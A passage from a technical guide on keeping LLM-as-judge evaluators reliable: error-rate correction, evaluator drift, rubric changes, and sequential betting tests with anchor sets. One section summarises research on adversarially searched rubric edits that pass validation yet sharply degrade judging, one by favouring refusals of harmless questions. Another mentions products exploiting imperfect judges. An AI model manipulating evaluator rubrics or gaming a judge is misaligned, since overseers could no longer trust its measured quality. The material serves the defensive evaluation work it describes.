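With old labels, PPI++ would hide most of the rise that the alert is supposed to detect. Lee and colleagues explain that Rogan–Gladen avoids this because it assumes only that recall and specificity have stayed the same, whereas PPI also assumes that the failure rate has. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, and their simulated rates run from 10% to 90%, which excludes the rare failures that most alerts are meant to detect. PPI++ therefore suits a weekly estimate for which staff label new answers, while Rogan–Gladen can turn each day's flags into a rough failure rate between those estimates.

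The table also shows that, at 2% failures, Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the evaluator. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction beats estimating the failure rate directly from the same number of labels. Recall and specificity need to be above about 85% when the failure rate is 50%, and above 98% when it is 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini qualified on an easier set. The corrected rate can still be useful for a daily alert, because the shop can calculate it without new labels every day.

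Another method, described in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows only error rates within a plausible range calculated from the labels. This restriction can bias the failure-rate estimate slightly but makes it vary less. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when combined with grouping outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

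### Comparing two versions of a product

Teams that want to know whether a release made the product worse may measure the evaluator's recall and specificity once, on the old version, and use them to correct the flags for both versions. Fiedler tested how this shared calibration performs when the evaluator judges one model's outputs more accurately than another's.

The simulations compared two models whose accuracy differed by five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, applying a shared Rogan–Gladen correction to both gave a larger error than using the uncorrected flags, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias but gave much wider intervals. PPI++, which also used separate labels for each model, stayed reliable throughout.

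Fiedler then used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. Two larger models read the reasoning, but not the answer the small model had chosen, and judged whether it led to the right answer. The benchmark's answer key determined which answers were correct. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers. The last four columns give Gemma's failure rate minus Qwen's, in percentage points, so a negative figure means Gemma failed less often.

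| Subject and judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +8.9 | +0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.3 | +3.8 | +5.7 | +0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −4.8 | +12.7 | +33.0 | −14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −4.8 | +11.5 | +21.8 | −13.7 |

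In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction made it look far worse than Qwen, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The evaluator, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction assumed that false flags were as rare for Gemma as for Qwen, so it counted Gemma's extra false flags as real failures. It estimated Gemma's failure rate at 76% from a flagged share of 30%, when the true rate was 23%.

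Separate calibration did not make Rogan–Gladen usable in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, its interval ran from −53 to +64 points. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference about threefold. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most welcome answer.

The maths results are more worrying for a team that checks its evaluator first. The confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, so the error rates could have been the same for both models. The shared correction still produced a confident estimate of a difference between the models when there was almost none. Failing to find a change in J is weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially with few labels.

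A new version of the shop's assistant is like a second model. If it writes longer answers or quotes the policy more loosely, the evaluator may make more mistakes on it even though the evaluator hasn't changed. The shop should label a random sample from each version, estimate the two rates separately, and report J with an interval for each version. Where it can, it should run both versions on the same questions, as Fiedler did, because a hard question then affects both and the comparison varies less.

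### When a weak evaluator is enough

An evaluator can support a rate alert even if most of its individual flags are wrong. Suppose the shop had a much worse evaluator, with a recall of 50% and a specificity of 80%. At a failure rate of 2%, only about one flag in 20 would be right, so support agents should not open tickets from individual flags. But J would be 0.3, so if failures doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 in 100,000 answers a day, flags would rise by 600, from 20,600 to 21,200. Chance alone would change the count by more than about 360 flags from one day to the next only one time in 20, so it would rarely produce a rise of 600.

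Staff can notice the rise without correction because the number of false flags stays about the same each day. If the shop uses the same recall and specificity for both days, the change in the estimated failure rate is the change in the flag rate divided by J. Correction turns the rise into a number that staff can interpret, but it doesn't make the rise easier to detect.

The rate of false flags has to stay steady, though. If specificity fell from 80% to 79.4%, the weak evaluator would produce the same 600 extra flags. Traffic also varies by more than chance, because customers ask different questions at weekends and during sales. Before setting a threshold, the shop should check how much the flagged share moves in ordinary weeks.

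An evaluator can't support an alert if its J is close to zero, because the share of cases it flags hardly changes when the failure rate does. The panel that Luo and Gao audited at Meta had a J of −0.022, so a rise in failures would have slightly lowered the share it flagged.

If an evaluator never flags anything, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated check flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, but people confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

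In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125 conversations, but the check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An alert based on the notes might have worked, though nobody measured how many of them were right.

Recall can also depend on the kind of failure. The judge model in that study was better at detecting faults within one reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier messages, such as a reference to an item the customer had never ordered. If a release added only failures of the second kind, the number of failures could double with little change in the number of flags.

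### The smallest rise an alert can detect

Sampling error and calibration error together limit how small a rise in the failure rate the shop can detect. The table gives the smallest rise from 2% that the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting with its usual evaluator at a 5% significance level.

| Answers judged in each period | Same error rates assumed in both periods | Error rates measured again in each period | PPI++ with new labels in each period |
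|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 4.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 3.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 3.8 points | 1.8 points |

The third column assumes that staff label 100 failures and 900 acceptable answers in each period, and the last assumes that they label 1,000 random answers. In both cases, judging more answers soon stops helping because the number of labels limits how small a change can be detected. The second column keeps improving only because it assumes no calibration error. With 100,000 answers in each period, a fall in specificity of about 0.3 points would look the same as the smallest detectable rise in failures. These figures apply only to a single planned comparison. *Who Drifted* reports that testing again after every answer causes many more false alarms.

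Rarer failures make all of this harder. If only 0.1% of the shop's answers were failures, a doubling would raise the flagged share from 5.08% to 5.15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the shop would need about two weeks of answers from before the change and two weeks from after it. By then, about 2,800 customers would have received wrong answers. A fall in specificity from 95% to 94.92% could also have caused the same rise in flags.

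## How a validated evaluator loses accuracy

The shop measured its evaluator's recall at 80% and its specificity at 95%, and bases its alerts on those figures. Both rates can later change without anyone noticing. *Evaluator drift* is a loss of agreement over time between an evaluator and the standard it should apply. It has four causes, and each affects the dashboard differently.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a dashboard would show |
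|---|---|---|
| The judge model, or the service that runs it | Rubric, outputs, users, standard | Usually a sudden jump or drop in the flagged share |
| The rubric or prompt | Judge model, outputs, users, standard | A jump or drop on the day of the edit, or nothing if new errors cancel out |
| The outputs or the users | The whole evaluator, standard | Often a gradual change, sometimes in the wrong direction |
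| The standard | The whole evaluator, outputs, users | Nothing |

Several of these causes can occur at once. A team that adopts a new judge model often rewrites the prompt in the same week, and then can't tell which change moved the flagged share.

### The judge model changes

Rohlfs and colleagues describe a vendor's model upgrade that cut MagicSchool's pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. If the outputs were similar to earlier ones, the new model rejected at least 86 of every 97 that the old one would have passed. A drop that large is hard to overlook, but a smaller shift would be much easier to mistake for a change in the product.

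Smaller shifts seem to be common. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judge models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average mark changed between versions in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. On a dashboard, that drop would have looked like a sharp decline in pupils' writing. Agreement with human marks rose in two pairs, fell in two and did not clearly change in the fifth. The human marks came from practice websites and may be unreliable, but that doesn't affect the comparison between two models marking the same essays.

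An average can also hide changes in the verdicts on individual outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompts. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on weak, middling and strong proposals. Moving the pass mark for Qwen would correct the average, but not every verdict. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could restore the old verdicts. Gemma 4 was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones on a small test set, so an upgrade can improve an evaluator and still invalidate its old error rates.

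Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific explanation for each, so staff who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. The same model still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones, so one team's successful upgrade is weak evidence that another team's will succeed.

A team can avoid surprise upgrades by *pinning* the judge model, which means requesting one exact version by name. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will not change. Some models older than the 4.6 generation also have a short name that points to the latest dated version, so pinning them requires the full ID. Even when the model is pinned, the software around it, such as its safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and slightly alter its behaviour.

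Pinning doesn't make verdicts repeatable either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), rerunning a pinned judge model changed about 5% of verdicts for one version of Claude Sonnet and 15% for another. So a new version can be noisier than the old one even if their averages are the same.

Providers also retire pinned models. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge model in most of MagicSchool's evaluators, on its own platforms on November 30, 2026. Any team still using it there had to choose a new judge model, and the old accuracy figures don't apply to the replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

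The dashboard can become misleading when the evaluator's model is retired. Google's *model versions* says that requests to a retired model typically return an error. If the shop's software treats a missing verdict as a pass, the flagged share will drop to zero even if the assistant hasn't improved.

Moving to a new model or service can force other changes. Anthropic's October 2026 API version no longer accepts a temperature setting, which controls how much a model's output varies from run to run, so a team that validated its evaluator at temperature 0 can't reproduce that setup there. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and graders to close on November 30, 2026, so teams that relied on them had to rebuild their evaluators elsewhere.

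### Someone edits the rubric or prompt

Teams usually edit a rubric to fix a known problem, such as false flags on correct refusals, and then check that the evaluator's agreement with human labels hasn't fallen. This check can miss a serious loss of accuracy if the labels cover only some of the outputs the evaluator will judge.

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *When Rubrics Backfire*), Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for rubric edits that would pass such a check and still do harm. A judge model, Qwen3-14B, chose the better of two responses under a rubric, and the researchers compared its choices with human preferences. They used four pairs of datasets. In each pair, one dataset was the benchmark for validating the rubric, and the other represented the *target domain*, the material a team would later use the rubric on.

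An automated search produced many rewordings of the rubric. It kept only those that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark questions, then picked the one of these that did worst on a sample from the target domain. The researchers then measured accuracy on questions that the search had not used.

In the worst case, which concerned the harmlessness of responses, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6% while accuracy on the target domain fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, barely better than guessing. In the other three pairs, accuracy on the target domain fell by 4.6 to 9.5 points.

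Reading the rubrics would probably not have exposed the problem. Human readers and two language models compared the rubrics without knowing which had been edited, and they tended to prefer the edited ones. One edited rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest response, which sounds sensible but led the judge to favour refusals even for harmless questions.

These large falls came from a deliberate search for them, so they show how much a validation can miss rather than the effect of a typical edit. When Ding and colleagues optimised the rubric only for the benchmark, the same judge's accuracy on the target domain changed by −4.7 to +2.4 points. Random rewordings lowered it by 2.1 to 4.7 points. Even a loss of that size would matter to the shop, where a one-point fall in specificity adds about 1,000 false flags a day.

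Requiring the edited rubric to pass on a second benchmark reduced the accuracy loss by about a third to a half in three of the pairs, but in the worst case it did not reduce the 27.9-point fall at all. A majority vote of three judge models recovered at most 3.7 points. The shop would do better to test each edit on labelled answers from every kind of question it handles, so that an edit about refunds is also tested on questions about warranties and deliveries.

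The dashboard may not reveal a bad edit. Suppose an edit cuts the evaluator's recall from 80% to 55% and its specificity from 95% to 94.5%. If 2% of answers are failures, the evaluator now flags 50 fewer failures and 49 more acceptable answers in every 10,000, so the flagged share stays at about 6.5%.

An edit can also have no effect, as was the case for most of the reversed criteria in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. But Zhang and Yang found that adding unrelated facts to the prompt moved Qwen's scores at least as much as adding relevant ones. So if the layout of the policy page the evaluator reads changes, the shop should treat that as an edit, even if the policy stays the same.

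### The outputs or the users change

An evaluator can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In the shop's labelled sample, recall was about 96% in English, 40% in Spanish and 90% overall. If the shop expands in Spain and half its failures are then in Spanish, overall recall will fall to 68%, even though recall in each language is unchanged. If the assistant's failure rate stays the same, the flagged share will fall slightly, and the assistant will appear to have improved.

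*PromptOps* reports an experiment on this kind of drift, using online-shopping conversations in German and English that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A judge model scored 500 turns in sequence, and the researchers measured its error as the average distance between its scores and the human ones. After turn 214, they switched abruptly to conversations with a different spread of human scores.

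A program retuned the judge's prompt six times during each run, using the human ratings of the turns so far. The table shows results for one tuning method, which rewrote only the rubric, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge model. Each figure is the median of three runs on one of the three kinds of shift tested.

| Turns | Error with retuned rubric | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, just before the shift | 0.37 | 58% lower |
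| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417, after the next retuning | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500, after the last retuning | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The second and third columns imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 at the shift, while the retuned rubric's error nearly doubled. The new conversations were therefore not harder to judge. The retuned rubric had probably become too specialised to the earlier ones. The researchers also consider this likely but did not test it. A team that keeps tuning its evaluator on last month's labels may be making it more likely to lose accuracy when conversations change.

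Results varied by method, but all 12 combinations of judge model and tuning method tested lost some of their advantage over the original prompt right after the shift. By the end, all 12 were ahead of it again, though most by a smaller margin than before the shift.

The recovery depended on unusually good feedback. The program received the average human rating of every turn immediately. A real shop gets labels for only a small share of its answers, often days later, and its staff sometimes disagree. The experiment shows that retuning can repair an evaluator after a shift, but it doesn't show that a shop could gather enough labels to do so this quickly.

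### Fixing the product with the evaluator's own flags

The outputs also change when a team uses its evaluator to improve the product. Most teams do this in some form, since finding faults to fix is a main reason to have an evaluator.

Suppose 200 of every 10,000 answers are failures, and the shop's evaluator catches 160 of them. Staff study the flags and fix the causes, which removes 90% of the failures that the evaluator catches and none of those it misses. That leaves 56 failures per 10,000 answers, of which the evaluator catches 16. The assistant is much better, but the evaluator's recall has fallen from 80% to 29%. If the shop still uses the old recall to estimate the failure rate from the share of answers flagged, it will get about 0.2% when the true rate is almost 0.6%.

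Nobody gamed the evaluator in this example. The risk is greater if a program adjusts the assistant to raise its pass rate, because the rate rises both when answers improve and when the evaluator passes more bad answers.

Ding and colleagues measured how an evaluator's mistakes can carry over to a product. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on preferences from the judge with the original rubric, and another on preferences from the judge with the harmfully edited rubric. A different model then compared the two versions' responses to questions from the target domain. It chose the responses from the edited-rubric version only 40% of the time on helpfulness and 42% on harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference. That version also did worse on benchmark questions, even though the edited rubric had passed validation on that benchmark.

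Evidence on whether optimising a product against a judge model leads it to exploit the judge's weaknesses is more mixed. Zhang and Yang cite several papers reporting that optimisation can exploit imperfect judges. In their own experiment, revising proposals for six rounds with a judge's feedback gave no detectable advantage specific to that judge. The comparison was small and could rule out only moderate or large effects, and six rounds of revision apply far less pressure than a training run. Until there is better evidence, a team that tunes its product on a judge's feedback should keep some human labels that neither the product nor the evaluator has been tuned on.

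### The standard changes

Suppose the head of customer service decides that answers about returns must say who pays the postage. In every 10,000 answers, 300 that used to be acceptable leave this out, so the true failure rate rises from 2% to 5%. The evaluator still applies the old rubric. If it flags those 300 answers at its usual false-flag rate of 5%, it will catch 15 of them, and its recall will fall to 35% (175 of 500 failures). The share of all answers it flags will stay at 6.5%.

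The decision might also come from a court or a regulator, or staff might reach it gradually as they read more answers, through criteria drift. In every case, the flagged share on the dashboard jumps only when somebody updates the evaluator, although customers may have been getting those failing answers for months.

### When to suspend or renew a validation

Each kind of change affects the shop's existing labels differently, and this largely determines how much a new validation costs.

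| Event | Can the shop reuse its old labels? |
|---|---|
| New judge model, provider, API version or setting | Yes. It can run the old and new evaluators on the same answers before switching. |
| Edit to the rubric, prompt or final rule | Yes, apart from labels that guided the edit, and only for the kinds of question they cover. |
| New version of the assistant, or a new language, product or group of users | Only for the old kinds of output. It needs a random sample of the new ones. |
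| A round of fixes based on flags | Only partly. It needs new labels on passed answers to find the failures that remain. |
| New rule, policy or legal decision | Only where the new standard gives the same verdict. It has to relabel the rest. |
| Unexplained jump in the flagged share, or missing verdicts | Unclear until staff find the cause. |

Rechecking the evaluator after replacing the judge model is often cheapest, because the shop pays only for the model's calls. Rechecking it after adopting a new standard can be the most expensive, because people may have to reread many answers before they can test anything.

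After some of these events, the shop should immediately stop relying on the old validation. If the judge model has changed without a test, the shop shouldn't page anyone or report a failure rate based on the old figures. It can leave the evaluator running and record the verdicts while staff read a random sample of answers until they have new figures. A planned edit or upgrade needn't interrupt alerts or reporting if the shop tests the new evaluator before switching to it.

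Checks on a calendar schedule would miss many of these events. Suppose the shop validates its evaluator every quarter, and specificity falls from 95% to 93% the day after a check. At 100,000 answers a day, that adds about 1,960 false flags a day, or roughly 176,000 before the next check. Vendors' notice periods can also be shorter than a quarter. Anthropic announced on September 30 that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30, so a team that checked its evaluators in mid-September and mid-December would have missed both dates.

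*PromptOps* gives some direct evidence on when to retune the prompt. In one comparison, the researchers retuned it whenever the average error on recent turns passed a limit, instead of at fixed points. Seven of the eight settings they tried did at least as well as the fixed schedule. For the method that rewrote only the rubric, the error over the whole run was 0.47 with the most responsive setting and 0.53 with the fixed schedule. However, the most responsive setting retuned the prompt more often and again relied on an immediate human rating for every turn.

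The shop still needs regular checks, because a gradual rise in Spanish-speaking customers or a small change to a vendor's servers may go unannounced. It can set the interval between checks based on how many wrong alerts it could tolerate if the evaluator failed the day after a check.

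## Telling a worse product from a changed evaluator

When the shop's evaluator goes from flagging 6.5% of answers to flagging 8.5%, the assistant's failure rate may have risen from 2% to about 4.6%, or about 2,600 more wrong answers a day. Alternatively, the assistant may be as good as before, and the evaluator's specificity may have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Acting on the wrong explanation hurts customers. If the evaluator changed and the shop withdraws its latest release, customers lose the improvements and the alert keeps firing. They keep getting wrong answers if the assistant got worse but staff decide the evaluator is too strict.

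In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe how Netflix uses a judge model to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. They take a lasting drop in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse, but a stricter judge would cause the same drop.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

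Before looking for the cause, the shop has to know that the change is more than chance. If nothing has changed, a single significance test that sends an alert when the p-value is below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating the test raises that chance. If the shop tests each day's answers separately, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

Pooling old and new data only partly reduces the false alarms caused by repeated testing. In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to Gluud and Thorlund's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (2025). The rate would be 40% if the ten tests were independent, but they share much of their data. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, an essay on website experiments, gives a rate of 26.1%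 for an example with a test after every observation.

To correct for ten tests, McPherson lowered the p-value threshold to 1.07%. This works if the team decides in advance how many times it will test, but a production monitor has no planned end. If it keeps testing at a fixed threshold, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this problem to the 1940s and quote a 1954 description of it as "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

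### Betting against "nothing has changed"

*Anytime-valid* tests control the false-alarm rate however often the team checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, places a bet that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, so the claim is probably false if the gambler's wealth grows large.

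Suppose the shop wants to know whether its evaluator has become stricter. It keeps a set of old answers that staff marked acceptable, of which the evaluator originally flagged 5%, and occasionally reruns the evaluator on a random one. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.9 if the evaluator flags the answer and by 0.9 if it doesn't. The bet is fair as long as the evaluator still flags 5%, because the average multiplier is then 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.

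| Old answer | Evaluator's verdict | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Flag | 2.9 | 2.35 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.9 | 2.11 |
| 5 | Flag | 2.9 | 6.13 |
| 6 | Pass | 0.9 | 5.52 |
| 7 | Pass | 0.9 | 4.97 |
| 8 | Flag | 2.9 | 14.40 |
| 9 | Pass | 0.9 | 12.96 |
| 10 | Flag | 2.9 | 37.59 |

If the shop set its alarm at a wealth of 20, the tenth answer would trigger it. If the evaluator had instead flagged one answer in 20, as it used to, the wealth after 20 answers would be 0.39.

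If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, the gambler would finish with more than 1 on average, which fair bets can't produce.

The gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the result and can't risk more than the current wealth. Within those limits, the size of the bet can depend on earlier results, and it strongly affects how soon the alarm comes. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use the approximation

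observations needed ≈ log(1/α) / g

where g is the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth per observation. If the shop's evaluator now flags 20% of the acceptable answers, the bet in the table raises the alarm after about 23 answers. If it flags 7%, that bet is too large and tends to lose money, and even the best bet needs about 800 answers. A rise from 5% to 7% would add nearly 2,000 false flags a day, so the shop has reason to care about changes this small.

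### Anchor sets and the guard window

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of human-labelled outputs that the evaluator scores repeatedly. A new version of the assistant can't affect the results, because the outputs are already written. If the evaluator's verdicts change by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has changed.

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li runs two betting tests in parallel, one on an anchor set and one on the live product. For the product test, a cheap judge model scores every output and a stronger, more expensive one scores a random sample. The test combines the two sets of scores using a form of prediction-powered inference. For each topic and each quality, such as helpfulness, it checks whether the strong judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

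For the anchor test, the strong judge re-scores a random anchor after every fifth output. The test compares the gap between the judge's score and the human label with the average gap at the start. A judge that has always scored a little high therefore raises an alarm only if that gap changes. For each quality, the test places one bet that the judge has become more lenient and another that it has become stricter. With five qualities, that makes ten bets, so Li raises the alarm level from 10 to 100 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%.

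A changed judge also scores live outputs, so a stricter one can set off the product test before the anchors reveal the cause. Li therefore waits for a set number of outputs, the *guard window*, before blaming the product. The method gives one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither test has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor test raised an alarm before the product test, or within the guard window after it.
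- **System:** the product test raised an alarm and the anchor test stayed quiet throughout the guard window.

If both tests raise an alarm within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also got worse. Li's reason is that the product alarm relied on scores from a judge that had changed.

### How well the anchors worked

Li simulated the streams of outputs using two datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Each stream had 1,200 outputs, with a sudden change after the first 300. Li ran 60 streams for each condition. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

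Li made two realistic changes to the judge. The first replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by up to 0.07. Li calls this a silent version bump, though it also switches from Google's Pro models to its Flash models. For the second, Li kept the original model but told it to be strict and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

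The table shows the results with 200 anchors and one anchor scored after every five outputs. Delays are medians, counted in outputs after the change.

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Delay | 498 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, window of 50 outputs | 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
| Same, window of 300 outputs | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
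| Delay | 370 | 205 |
| Worse product blamed on the product, window of 50 outputs | 41 of 60 runs | 56 of 60 runs |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The z-test in the last row is an ordinary significance test, which Li repeated on a moving window of recent scores after every anchor score. It was much faster than the betting test, but it raised an alarm before anything had changed in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 10 of 60 TL;DR runs.

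The stricter prompt is a better test than the new model of whether the method can find the cause. The new model scored more generously, and the product test detects only falling scores, so the method was unlikely to attribute that change to the product.

The figures for the stricter prompt need some care because the product also got worse in half of the 120 runs, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there. On HelpSteer2, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts came from such runs. A shop that got this verdict in one of those runs would know not to trust its dashboard, but would still have to find out that its assistant was giving more wrong answers.

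### Too few anchors, scored too rarely

With 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 outputs, the method detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the product test reacted long before the anchor test did. As a result, the method wrongly reported a product change in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs, even though only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one scored after every five outputs, these errors fell to 0 and 5 runs, respectively.

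A better product test can therefore make the verdicts worse if the check on the anchors doesn't improve with it. On HelpSteer2, with the stricter prompt and a window of 50 outputs, the share of runs wrongly attributed to the product rose from 3% to 33% as the product test used more of the strong judge's scores. A wider window reduces these errors but lengthens the wait before the method can attribute a change to the product.

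In the comparison with 50 anchors, Li changed both the number of anchors and the scoring rate, but the two matter for different reasons. The scoring rate affects the delay. With the number of anchors held at 200, scoring one anchor after every 20 outputs instead of every five lengthened the delay on HelpSteer2 from 430 to 830 outputs.

A small change in the evaluator can go unnoticed if there are too few anchors. Suppose a change makes the shop's evaluator wrongly flag another 2% of acceptable answers. With 50 acceptable anchors, there is a 36% chance that none is affected, in which case re-scoring them won't reveal the change, however many times it is done. That chance falls to 2% with 200 acceptable anchors.

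Li's full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. Of those 64 points, the anchors account for 20, the strong judge's sample of live outputs for 30, and the cheap judge for most of the rest. A version costing 21% as much as scoring every output with the strong judge missed most cases in which the product got worse.

Anchors are much cheaper for a large product because the delay depends on how many anchors the judge has scored. A delay of 498 outputs is about 100 anchor scores. Scoring all 200 anchors costs 31 cents at Li's price of $0.00156 per call, so the shop could do it every hour for about $7.50 a day.

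In the simulation, the unchanged judge always returned the score that Li had stored for an anchor, but real judge models vary from run to run even when pinned. The shop should therefore set its baseline by running the evaluator on the anchors several times. Otherwise, an unusually lenient first run could make the evaluator seem to have become stricter later.

### Control charts and other monitors

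Factories and laboratories have long had a similar problem with their measuring instruments. A laboratory can regularly weigh the same piece of metal, called a *check standard*, to find out whether its scales have changed. *How are bias and variability controlled?*, from the handbook of the American standards agency NIST, warns that a lasting change in these measurements can also mean that the check standard has changed or been damaged.

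Anchors can also become unreliable. If the evaluator loads the shop's current policy page whenever it scores an anchor, a new refund period will change its verdicts on old answers. The shop should store each anchor with the policy page that applied when staff labelled it.

The traditional tool for following such measurements is the *Shewhart chart*, which raises an alarm when a single point falls outside fixed limits. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains that these charts are slow to catch small shifts and that adding rules to catch them causes many more false alarms. It recommends charts that add up evidence over time, such as CUSUM charts.

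Li tried a related method, Page–Hinkley, on the same anchor scores. It kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the new model in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. It also needed 60 unchanged streams to set its alarm level, which a team with a new evaluator wouldn't have.

Control charts have an advantage after a long quiet period, though. A gambler who keeps placing the bet in the shop's example slowly loses money while nothing changes. If the evaluator starts flagging 20% of acceptable anchors after 1,000 quiet scores, the gambler must win back so much that the alarm takes about another 390 scores. Li's method reduces this problem by shrinking bets that keep losing. But Li's streams changed after only 60 anchor scores, so they don't show how the method would perform after months of quiet.

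*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) combines the two approaches. In its betting version of CUSUM, the gambler starts again from 1 whenever the wealth falls below 1. With an alarm level of 10,000, the shop would detect the same change after about 70 scores. The guarantee is different and suits a monitor that runs for years. False alarms will happen eventually, but on average at least 10,000 scores apart.

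Any of these guarantees can fail if the data don't meet its assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a betting test to monitor models that forecast things such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The test assumed that, without a change, every ordering of its scores would be equally likely. On artificial data that met this assumption, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On unaltered real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee allowed for only about seven. A version built with Shin and colleagues' method also raised an alarm every time.

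Real measurements often depend on the ones before them. The shop's customers ask different questions at weekends and during sales, so a test of whether the flagged share is *exactly* 6.5% would eventually raise a false alarm. A bet against "the expected flagged share is at most 7%" remains valid as long as ordinary variation doesn't push the expected share above 7%. The anchor test is safer because the shop picks the anchors at random. Han and Qu recommend testing the whole monitor on data known to be unchanged and publishing the number of alarms.

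They also found that an automatic response can do more damage than the alarm. In one run, repeated alarms led the software to adjust its forecasting model so aggressively that a single error became 12 times as large. A shop whose software rewrites the rubric after every alarm would take a similar risk.

Other recent monitors use the same mathematics for different questions. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses it to detect when a model's stated probabilities stop matching events, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies it to credit-risk models. Lenders eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay, but the shop may never learn that an answer was wrong unless somebody reads it.

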